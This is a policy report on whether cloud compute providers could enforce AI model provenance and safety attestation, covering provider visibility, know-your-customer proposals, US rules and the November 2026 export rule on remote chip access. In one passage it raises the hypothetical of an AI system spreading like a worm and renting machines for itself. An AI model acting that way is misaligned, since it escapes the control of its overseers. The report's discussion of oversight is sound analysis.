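# Enforcing model provenance and safety attestation through compute providers

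## What compute providers are and what they could ask of AI deployers

A compute provider is a company that gives others access to computing hardware for training or running AI models. Most smaller companies that offer an AI product don't own the specialised chips it runs on, but rent them by the hour over the internet. Because the provider can switch those machines off, researchers and governments have considered enforcing AI rules through it. The provider could ask each customer where a model came from, or whether the model passed safety tests, and turn away anyone who had no answer.

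*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) describes at length how compute providers could help enforce AI rules, for example by refusing to run an unlicensed or non-compliant model. It argues that hardware is a useful point of control because regulators can detect it, measure it and keep it from particular people. They can't do the same with model weights, which are easy to copy. But the paper is about frontier AI, the most capable models, which run on very large clusters. Whether a provider could enforce rules on a small company in the same way depends on what it sells to that company and how much of the company's activity it can see.

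### From the chip to the deployer

A deployer is a company or person that offers a service built on an AI model, whether or not it trained the model. An example would be a five-person firm that sells an assistant for tenants with questions about housing law. Rather than train a model from scratch, the firm might start with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run, from a site such as Hugging Face, where developers publish weights. It then fine-tunes the model by continuing the training on a few thousand tenancy questions with lawyers' answers, which produces a new set of weights. The firm becomes a deployer once it offers the resulting model through a website.

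The firm depends on a chain of suppliers, most of which it never deals with directly. Nvidia designs most of the chips for this kind of work, and contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make them. A data-center operator provides the building, electricity, cooling and network connections. The company that rents out the chips may run the building itself or lease space in someone else's. The few very large general cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. Some deployers use another company between themselves and the company renting out the chips, such as Fireworks AI, which sells infrastructure for running models and training them further.

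A real chain of this kind came to light in 2026, though the deployer was a much bigger company. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 as its own, without naming any outside base. Its executives then acknowledged that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Moonshot said the integration ran through Fireworks AI under an authorised partnership. The licence allows commercial use, as VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* notes, and the model has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Cursor had changed the model a good deal. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes further pretraining on a large body of code, then reinforcement learning (training by trial and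 reward) in a simulation of the setting where the model would work. The companies in the chain knew where the model came from, but customers could not learn this from the launch announcement.

### Rented machines and managed models

The tenancy firm can put its model online in two ways, and they differ enormously in what the cloud company gets to see.

The firm can rent bare machines. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which gives the US standards institute's standard definitions, calls this Infrastructure as a Service. The customer can "deploy and run arbitrary software", including an operating system, while the provider keeps control of the physical equipment. The firm rents a machine with, say, eight AI chips, copies its weights onto it and installs a program that answers requests. No employee of the cloud company has to approve any of this. Mell and Grance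 list self-service without human interaction among the essential characteristics of cloud computing.

A deployer can also use a managed model service, such as Amazon Bedrock, in which the cloud company hosts the model and the customer only sends requests. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer pre-configured models from their definition of a compute provider. That exclusion is awkward when the question is about small deployers, because the big cloud companies sell both raw compute and managed models, and they can see far more of what a deployer is doing when it uses a managed model.

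| What the provider can see | Infrastructure rental | Managed model service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes, though customers can falsify much of it | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Chips and hours used | Yes, for billing, and very hard to falsify | Yes; the provider runs the chips itself |
| Power draw and network traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Code and weights | No, by design | The provider hosts the model, but not the customer's own application |
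| Prompts and answers | No, by design | Software can screen them, and in some cases staff can read them |

AWS says it designed its rental service so that no person or system can log in to the host computers, read a rented machine's memory or see the customer's stored data. Its operators have a limited set of logged administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS acknowledges that, as a result, its engineers sometimes cannot examine a subtle fault in place and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware. Because a policy change alone would not give it access, a provider with this kind of system would have to rebuild part of it to inspect models, or get the customer to supply the evidence.

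A compute provider can use billing records and meters to estimate fairly well how much computation a customer has used. It multiplies the peak speed of the chips by the hours of use and an assumed rate of utilisation. Eight chips that each perform about 10^15 operations per second, at 34% utilisation for 30 days, perform roughly 7 × 10^21 operations. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, about 14,000 times as many. This measure can establish only that the tenancy firm is a small customer.

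Patterns of use are more informative, since a machine that serves the public exchanges traffic with the internet all day, while a large training run mostly does not. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on records of over 3,000 workloads, that told ten model architectures apart with 95% accuracy. They doubt that this accuracy would hold in a commercial data center, because researchers had mostly generated the labelled data by running the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware. They also think a 5% error rate may be too high when false alarms go to a regulator. Better accuracy would not help much in determining a model's origin, though, because two models with the same architecture do essentially the same arithmetic whatever their weights contain. An original release and a copy retrained to stop refusing dangerous requests should draw power in nearly identical patterns.

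In a managed service, the provider can watch what the model does. Microsoft checks prompts and answers for harmful content in real time, for both original and fine-tuned models. How closely a provider watches can depend on whose model it is. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, though some customers are exempt until the end of 2026. AWS staff may review any of this traffic that classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic. It exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from this retention and lists no other open-weight model as subject to it. In an earlier version of the page, AWS described the whole process as automated, with no human review.

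### What a provider could ask for

The simplest thing a compute provider could ask for is proof of the customer's identity. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish and record who a customer is before serving them, and a cloud company could do the same. Under its customer agreement of June 2026, AWS requires a valid email address and a valid means of payment. In Beijing, the company Sinnet contracts with customers for AWS services and can demand a business licence or government-issued identification. It may restrict, suspend or close the account of a customer who fails to provide it. There is no technical obstacle to checking customers' identities and refusing service to those who fail the check.

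A provenance check examines who released a model, what it was derived from, and whether anyone has altered it. The tenancy firm would have to show which developer's release it started from, that its download matched the published files, and what training it then added. AWS asks for none of this in its acceptable use policy, which dates from July 2021 and bans illegal activity, incitement to violence, child sexual abuse material, attacks on computer systems and spam. The closest it comes is a clause in its service terms that makes customers responsible for the licences of any software they run.

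A safety attestation is a signed statement, by a person, an auditor or a machine, that a specific model passed specific tests or runs with specific safeguards. When the firm fine-tuned the model it had downloaded, it made new weights. Fine-tuning can weaken the original developer's safety training, so the developer's test results do not automatically carry over, and somebody has to test the adapted version. There is a small precedent on Bedrock, where, according to AWS, a fine-tuning job can fail if automated tests find the model's responses inconsistent with the licence terms and policies of the company that supplied the model. The customer may still have to pay for the job.

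None of these checks can replace another, because a customer whose identity has been verified can still run a stolen model, and an authentic copy of a well-known model can still be dangerous.

### What a refusal consists of

Heim and colleagues list several degrees of refusal: the provider can withhold machines until the customer shows proof of approval, slow its access, turn off one workload, fine it, or close the account and report it to the authorities. They also distinguish between acting against an account and acting against a particular model. Providers already close accounts routinely, but they judge that blocking one model is not currently possible unless the provider sees the customer's code or data. In infrastructure rental, refusal therefore affects the customer's whole account. If the tenancy firm keeps its website and customer records on the same account, those go down with the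 model.

Cloud contracts already let providers set new conditions and cut off customers who break them. AWS, for example, can suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. It can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately if a government requests it. After an ordinary termination, a customer that has paid its bills has 30 days to retrieve its data, but AWS doesn't promise this after a termination for cause. AWS gives customers two business days to remove content that breaks its rules before it acts itself. It can also amend the customer agreement by posting a new version on its website, which takes effect immediately, so it could require provenance documents without negotiating with small firms.

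What the firm loses is the use of the machines. If it kept a copy of its weights, it still has the model.

### When a refusal works

Lawyers call a party in the provider's position a gatekeeper. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) describes a more active version, in which firms must reserve the right in their contracts to inspect third parties, and must pressure or punish those who break the rules. He thinks this is a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme creates a large area of unaccountable private authority.

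A compute provider can enforce provenance and safety requirements only if it can observe whether a customer meets them, it has a reason to act on what it observes, and a customer it refuses cannot easily get compute elsewhere. If any of these conditions fails, the requirements bind only customers who would have complied anyway.

The tenancy firm shows how demanding this is. The provider can establish who is renting its machines but cannot see which model the firm runs on them. It could ask for documents, but a dishonest firm could send those of a tested model and then load a different one. To prevent this, the provider needs a way to tie the documents to the running software. The main candidate is remote attestation, a protocol in which hardware signs a record of the software loaded on it so that a distant party can check it.

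The incentive to act is also weak. The provider earns money on every hour the firm rents, and AWS already requires customers to cover its losses from third-party claims about their use of the service. An indemnity from a five-person firm would not cover much of the loss from a serious lawsuit, so the provider still has some reason to fear liability. But without a law or other outside pressure, it seems to have little reason to turn away a paying customer over missing paperwork.

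The firm could also go elsewhere, since its model and code are files that one machine can run. This is part of why even advocates of governing AI through hardware hesitate to do so at this scale. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such schemes altogether. They consider hardware controls most appropriate for risks from a small number of compute-intensive models, and note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations. Controls tight enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

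Leaving is hardest where a market runs on fixed, shared infrastructure, meaning a network that everyone must connect to and no user can easily replace. The telephone network is the usual example. If a business loses its line, building a private network does not help, because its callers are all on the old one.

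## Proposals and rules to make cloud companies check their customers

Few businesses can operate without a bank account, so governments have for decades required banks to check their customers. US banks must verify identities, look more closely at risky customers, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. Microsoft had already called for one, and Egan and Heim worked out what it would involve.

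Egan and Heim started from a gap in US export controls. From October 2022 the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on these rentals because they thought renting leaves the US with more control than selling does. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time and can see from its bills how much each one uses, whereas nobody can recall a chip once it has left the country. They also expected a record of the largest customers to be useful within the US, since the government could use it to see who was training the most powerful models.

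### A scheme modelled on banking

The scheme would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim define as a total number of operations. They suggest starting at about the number used to train GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million. Providers would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

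The check would resemble opening a corporate bank account. The customer would provide proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the name, birth date, home address and identification number of everyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would also describe in general terms what it wanted the chips for. The provider would compare all this with sanctions lists and with "high-risk" profiles drawn up by the government, and report any match. A customer might count as high-risk if the origin of its funding was unclear or if it requested far more compute than leading models need. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that every large customer is a real legal entity, so that an AI system spreading like a computer worm could not rent machines for itself.

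One item on Egan and Heim's list comes close to a safety attestation. If the US government made the leading AI companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, a provider could ask a customer to confirm that it followed safe-development practices before giving it access. The confirmation would cover the company's general practices, not whether a particular model had passed a particular test, and only companies training frontier models would give it. Egan and Heim exclude running finished models (inference) from their proposal. They also reject a threshold low enough to capture every model, because it would burden industry and produce too much information to be useful. They acknowledge that some small models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but would leave those to other safeguards.

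The argument depends heavily on the restriction to large customers. An order for thousands of chips costs tens of millions of dollars and usually goes through a sales team, which already wants to know whether the customer can pay. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it, so few cases would be doubtful. The tenancy-law firm from the previous section, by contrast, opens its account on a web page without speaking to anyone. To collect the same documents from every such firm, a provider would have to build a process that it does not need for its largest customers.

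The banking rules also ran into problems. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act for more than a decade, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers then began splitting large cash deposits into sums below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could do the same by splitting a training run among several providers. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to catch this, but sharing might violate antitrust law unless the government issued guidance or Congress protected them.

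Egan and Heim worried about shell companies that hide their real owners. They counted on a Treasury rule, due to start in January 2024, that would require US companies to report those owners to the government. But according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, the Treasury exempted all domestic companies in March 2025 and later made the exemption permanent, leaving only about 20,000 foreign companies subject to the rule. A cloud company could still ask an American corporate customer who owns it, but would have much less information to check the answer against.

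### Four jobs for a compute provider

In 2024 Heim, Egan and colleagues went beyond identity checks and described four roles for compute providers. As a securer, the provider protects model weights and training data against theft. As a record keeper, it records who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to a customer. As a verifier, it checks what customers tell it, and as an enforcer, it limits or refuses service. Denying compute over a model's origin or missing safety tests would require the provider to verify as well as enforce.

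The paper's most confident claim is that providers can verify two things without reading customer data: the type of workload and the amount of compute it uses. It outlines a procedure for verifying the type. The provider lists the hardware configurations on which a customer could train a frontier model, gathers labelled examples of workloads on them, and asks each customer to declare what it intends to do. Software then compares the declaration with the observed pattern, and staff follow up doubtful cases. A customer that declared a small experiment and then ran 20,000 closely linked chips at a steady rate for two months would attract attention. A single eight-chip server would not stand out by its scale, and its owner can truthfully declare "inference" whatever model is on it.

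According to Heim and colleagues, the provider cannot use this method to tell what data a customer trained on, whether the customer ran a given safety evaluation, or what the result was. To find out, it would have to read the customer's code or data, which they consider unacceptable. They hope customers may one day use security features in the chips to prove such facts without revealing anything else, though nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when they wrote.

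They also suggest that providers check documents. If the law required developers to notify the government before a large training run, the provider could ask for proof of the notification before releasing the chips. This check needs no access to the machine, but it does need an authority that issues a document the customer can show, and no such authority exists for small deployers in the US.

Providers also have conflicts of interest. Google trains its own models, Microsoft has close ties to OpenAI, and Amazon to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues think a provider might collude with an affiliated developer on false reports, so they propose outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers. A small deployer might instead worry about being unfairly rejected, because the company deciding whether its open-weight model has adequate documentation may also sell a competing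 managed model.

### Counting operations

Written out, the estimate of a customer's computation that Heim and colleagues call compute accounting is:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work actually achieves. Suppose the tenancy firm keeps its server for a year, about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, at 40% utilisation, and that the eight chips are Nvidia H100s, with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second each:

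8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^23 operations

At that rate the firm would need a thousand years to reach the 10^26 threshold of the 2023 executive order. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to perform 10^26 operations. With a peak of 10^15 operations per second, the formula gives about 38,000 chips, so they presumably assumed a lower speed. The difference between the two estimates hardly matters here, because either number of chips is far more than the tenancy firm would use.

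A provider can use its bills to calculate an upper limit on a customer's computing by assuming the chips were fully used. For the firm's server, the limit is about 2.5 × 10^23 operations. The bill is the same whether the chips are idle or busy, so for a better estimate the provider can measure activity, using counters built into the chips, traffic to and from their memory, or power draw. Heim and colleagues want providers to monitor the rate of computing as well as the total, because a developer could train a model for a few weeks with one provider and then continue with another. Neither provider would see the whole run, but both would see an unusually large cluster.

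Fine-tuning an existing model takes very little computation on this scale. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the firm fine-tuned a model with 30 billion parameters on 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 5 × 10^17 operations. This would take its server about three minutes, and it might also remove the model's safety training.

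Serving the public also takes little compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 10^23 operations would produce around 1.7 trillion tokens from the same model, or over three billion answers of 500 tokens. Chips serving live users are rarely used this fully, but even a tenth of this output would be about 300 million answers a year. A deployer can therefore reach many people while using a thousand times less compute than a threshold designed for frontier training.

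A government could lower the threshold. A threshold of 10^23 would cover every customer who kept one such server busy for a year, but the provider would still know only that the server had been busy. Heim and colleagues recognise that deployment may need other criteria, such as how many people use a system, whether it handles their voices or images, what access it has to the outside world and how far it acts without supervision. Most of these are facts about the application that the provider's meters don't record, so the provider would have to ask the customer.

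### Attempts at law

US governments have tried several times to make customer checks a legal requirement. None of these attempts specifically targeted small deployers, and by the end of 2026 none had created a general duty for cloud companies to verify their customers.

| Measure | Customers whom cloud companies would check | Status at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 13984 (January 2021) | Foreign customers of any size | Apparently in force, but no final rule carries out its identity checks |
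| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Foreign customers training very large models, and foreign customers of resellers | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal (January 2024) | Both of these groups | No final rule appears to exist |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Anyone renting enough compute to train a model above 10^26 operations | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
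| Executive order of June 2026 | None; it concerns developers of frontier models | In force, with voluntary participation |

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, a cybersecurity measure, on the last full day of his first term. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers under false or unrecorded names, using them for an attack and then moving on to new ones. They often rented through foreign resellers who kept no record of their customers. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended these measures to AI. Providers were to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers too.

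The department combined the two mandates in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed three years after the first order. It covered any American person or company renting out infrastructure, including US resellers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* describes the definition as broad, covering processing, storage, networks and other basic computing resources, including managed products, on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined". Neoclouds and hyperscalers would both have met this definition, but a service offering only a fixed menu of models probably would not have.

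Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme, adapted to its size and risks. The rule targeted foreign customers, but a provider cannot know who is foreign without asking everyone. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* notes that providers would therefore have tracked the identities of all customers and verified the foreign ones. The AI reports would have included the customer's name, address, telephone number and internet address, according to FedScoop. The proposal left the technical definition of a large model to the Secretary of Commerce.

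A Dutch tenancy firm renting one server would have had to prove its identity, because that part of the proposal had no compute threshold. The AI part would not have applied to the firm. Neither part would have required it to identify its model or show a test result.

The proposal included powers to refuse service on the basis of past conduct. After an investigation, the Secretary could have told providers to restrict or close the accounts of a particular foreign person with a pattern of malicious cyber activity. The Secretary could also have restricted customers from an entire country if enough people there used or resold American servers for attacks. Heim and colleagues point out that these authorities did not require providers to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might do harm later, and did not apply to Americans. They thought a domestic scheme would probably need new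 legislation.

Comments on the proposal closed in April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted, but relies on a March 2025 copy of the document. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the mandate for the AI reports. He did not revoke his own 2021 order in the same month, so the basis for identity checks seems to remain, almost six years later, without a rule to carry it out. Questions about customers have instead returned in an export rule of November 2026. That rule aims to keep China and other listed countries from renting large amounts of computing power, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

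California's legislature passed a domestic version in August 2024 as part of Senate Bill 1047, which is best known for the safety duties it would have placed on developers. The bill also covered operators of computing clusters, which it defined as machines joined by a fast network with a combined peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s by the figure used above. When a customer used enough of a cluster to train a model above 10^26 operations, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the compute for, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep the records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request.

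The bill would also have required operators to be able to promptly shut down any resources such a customer was using to train or operate models. This resembles the enforcement role that Heim and colleagues had described a few months earlier. Unlike the federal proposal, the bill did not distinguish between foreign and American customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, the narrower law on frontier developers that he signed a year later, imposes no comparable duties on cluster operators.

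Newsom's objection is a problem for anyone who wants to govern AI through compute providers. A law that met it would have to cover small models, whose risk can hardly be judged from a provider's records. Egan and Heim limited their scheme to the largest customers because a broader one would collect too much information and burden too many customers.

The federal government moved further from compulsory checks in 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an order on advanced AI and security that Trump signed on 2 June. The order sets up a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Some officials had earlier compared the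 planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, but the order provides that nothing in it shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The clause limits what officials can do under this order. An agency could not use the order to require providers to turn away models that lack a federal safety certificate, and the order creates no such certificate for an ordinary deployer to obtain. The clause does not bind Congress, and cloud companies can still set their own conditions.

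### Privacy, cost and the replies to them

In November 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the most detailed recent case against customer checks in AI, going through the assumptions behind them one by one. Its main example is an AI lab that must ask a business customer about its cybersecurity work and keep logs of the customer's use. Cato argues that these logs would show which companies were probing which systems and where the weak points were, so a thief or a disloyal employee could use them as a list of targets. Researchers and journalists who ask models how attacks work to defend against them might stop asking, or move to foreign and open-weight models.

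Much of Cato's objection does not apply to Egan and Heim's scheme. Providers would hold identity documents and records of chip-hours, which reveal far less about a customer than its prompts do. Heim and colleagues add that data-protection law mainly protects individuals, while frontier customers are large companies. This argument is weaker for smaller customers. The owner of a five-person firm would have to hand over a home address and passport number, and a provider with many thousands of such customers would hold data worth stealing. If providers also had to find out what each model was for, Cato's objection would apply almost in full.

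Cato also doubts that the banking model works. It cites a year in which US banks spent $59 billion on compliance and filed 28 million reports, which led to 275 investigations by the IRS, the US tax authority. That is about one investigation for every 100,000 reports. The count leaves out investigations by other agencies and those already under way that a report helped, so it understates how useful the reports are. Still, Congress complained in 1994 and again in 2001 that banks were filing too many reports of little value.

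Supporters can answer that banks file so many reports because the limit is only $10,000, and that a threshold at the level of frontier training would cover a handful of companies. This is a good answer for the scheme Egan and Heim designed, but not for a rule that requires documentation from every deployer. Small deployers would produce many nearly identical, mostly harmless files, which is what makes bank reporting so unproductive.

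Cloud companies and their allies raised more practical complaints about the 2024 proposal. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published no clear evidence of how criminals misuse rented servers or how identity checks would stop them. In an earlier round of comments, summarised by the Bureau of Industry and Security, most respondents expected substantial costs, and some thought skilled attackers would get around the checks. The Commerce Department had responded by letting each provider fit its programme to its own risks and offering an exemption to those with good measures against abuse. These concessions reduced the cost but did not address ITIF's objection about evidence, and an exempt provider might not have verified its foreign customers at all.

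The industry association i2Coalition, in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), asked that providers be able to rely on certifications from customers when deciding whether a training run had to be reported. In effect, the customer would sign a statement and the provider would file it. Chip-hours could expose a frontier developer that lied, but not the tenancy firm. The firm's signed statement could later serve as evidence of fraud, but only after something else had brought the firm to an investigator's attention.

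Cato expects honest firms to describe their work fully and dishonest ones to evade such checks by lying, spreading their tasks over several accounts or running open-weight models on their own hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that splitting up the work would be difficult for frontier training. A new generation of models tends to need about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold sits just above existing models, a developer would have to divide its run among more than ten providers to stay below it, and few providers have large enough clusters. This obstacle doesn't apply to a small deployer, which needs only one server from any willing provider.

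The provider may also be abroad. Several commenters warned that foreign customers would leave American cloud companies for competitors elsewhere. Supporters concede that a country acting alone could drive business to places with looser rules, a point made both by Egan and Heim and in the later paper. Heim and colleagues therefore discuss a club of countries with common standards, in which only members would have access to the most advanced chips. They warn that this could hurt the American chip industry, and that it would work only as long as the US and its partners kept their lead in making the chips.

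## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

US export law can still apply to an advanced AI chip after it leaves the country, which gives the US government some control over data centers abroad that use such chips. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published a rule restricting whom those data centers may rent their chips to. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and BIS is collecting comments until mid-January 2027.

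BIS wanted to close a gap in its earlier controls. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement applies wherever the company operates. But these companies could apparently still rent access to the chips, which was the gap Egan and Heim had pointed out. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of the most advanced AI chips as data centers there began to serve customers in China.

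In May 2025, BIS warned suppliers to investigate before going ahead if a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese companies, which it called a red flag. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the concern was possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The new rule instead sets a numerical limit, and with one exception it applies whatever the customer wants the chips for.

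### The threshold in chips

The rule concerns companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba ("restricted companies"). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, restricted companies with more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP".

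Total processing performance (TPP) is the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. In H100s, the threshold is therefore

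12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

so 758 chips exceed it. H100s usually come in servers of eight, and 95 servers hold 760. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers, by National Law Review's estimates:

| Nvidia hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
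| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

As chips get faster, the number needed to reach the threshold will keep falling unless BIS raises it. The threshold is already low compared with earlier rules. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have let a customer buy chips totalling 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. Running 758 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation performs about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order.

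The tenancy-law firm's single server, at 126,656 TPP, is still only about 1% of the limit. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a data center, apparently all of them together. If 95 small Chinese firms each rented one such server in the same building, the operator would be over the limit. The operator would therefore need a running total for all restricted companies, which means finding out where even its smallest customers have their headquarters.

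An operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads, even if they are only linked digitally. If a Chinese company can use 400 H100s in one country and 400 in another as a single pool, they count as 800. It would be much harder to catch a company that rented 400 from each of two unconnected providers, since the providers might not know about each other.

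The rule covers data centers outside the United States, including those that American companies run. It doesn't cover data centers inside the country, because their chips haven't been exported. A Chinese company can therefore still rent a thousand H100s in the United States without triggering the new control. The 2024 proposal on customer identification never became final.

### Who must ask whom

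A suppler needs a licence under the new control only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in the export regulations includes awareness that the use is highly probable. Because this test alone would give suppliers a reason not to ask questions, a note in the rule adds that they should obtain information about the data center's own KYC checks and be able to show it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country owns or controls any of the data center's customers, directly or indirectly. If the data center declines to answer, or can't, the supplier is presumed to have knowledge and may not ship without a licence unless it first resolves the doubt.

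BIS included indirect ownership to keep companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight interprets the note as going further than the basic definition of a restricted company, since it covers control as well as ownership. On that reading, a start-up in Singapore with a controlling investor in Shanghai would at least have to explain its relationship with that investor.

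The rule requires a licence for access "to or for" a restricted company. BIS explains in the preamble that this includes access by a permitted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides it with models. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) therefore advises companies to find out who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signs the contract.

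Suppose a neocloud in Norway orders 2,000 H100s from a server maker in Taiwan. It plans to rent 800 of them to a company in Berlin that trains models for other businesses. German investors own the Berlin company, so it is a permitted customer. But it will use the chips to train a customer-service model for an online retailer whose parent company is in Shanghai.

Before shipping, the server maker must ask the neocloud for its customer checks. The neocloud can't answer properly until it has asked the Berlin company who owns and controls it, whether it trains or supplies models for others, and for whom. The Berlin company then has to find out where the retailer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which it may never have had reason to ask. If everyone answers truthfully, the answers reach the server maker, which calculates that 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP and applies to BIS for a licence.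 BIS decides such applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply.

The Berlin company might instead refuse to name its client because the contract is confidential. The neocloud then can't tell the server maker who the client is, and the server maker has to assume it is a restricted company. The server maker would probably tell the neocloud to get an answer, find another customer or wait for a licence. If the Berlin company had wanted only 700 chips, the total would have been 11,082,400 TPP and the new control would not have required a licence. The neocloud would still have had to ask similar questions to make sure no other restricted company was using the rest of the chips.

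BIS's wording may cover more than contract work of this kind. A developer that rents 800 chips to train its own model and later sells the model to a Chinese company is also "providing" a model to that company. It is much less clear whether a developer "provides" a model to a Chinese company by publishing weights that anyone can download. A careful neocloud would have to ask its customers about their sales as well as their training contracts.

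None of this shows that the answers are true. The Berlin company could say that it is training the model for itself, and the neocloud, which sees only chip-hours and network traffic, would have trouble proving otherwise. But an investigator could later compare what the company said with the contract and the retailer's payments, which exist outside the data center.

### After the chips arrive

A data center can change customers without moving its chips. BIS therefore treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", a category that export law already covers. If the Berlin neocloud signed its Chinese client a year after the servers arrived, it would itself need authorisation. According to WilmerHale, this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the hardware.

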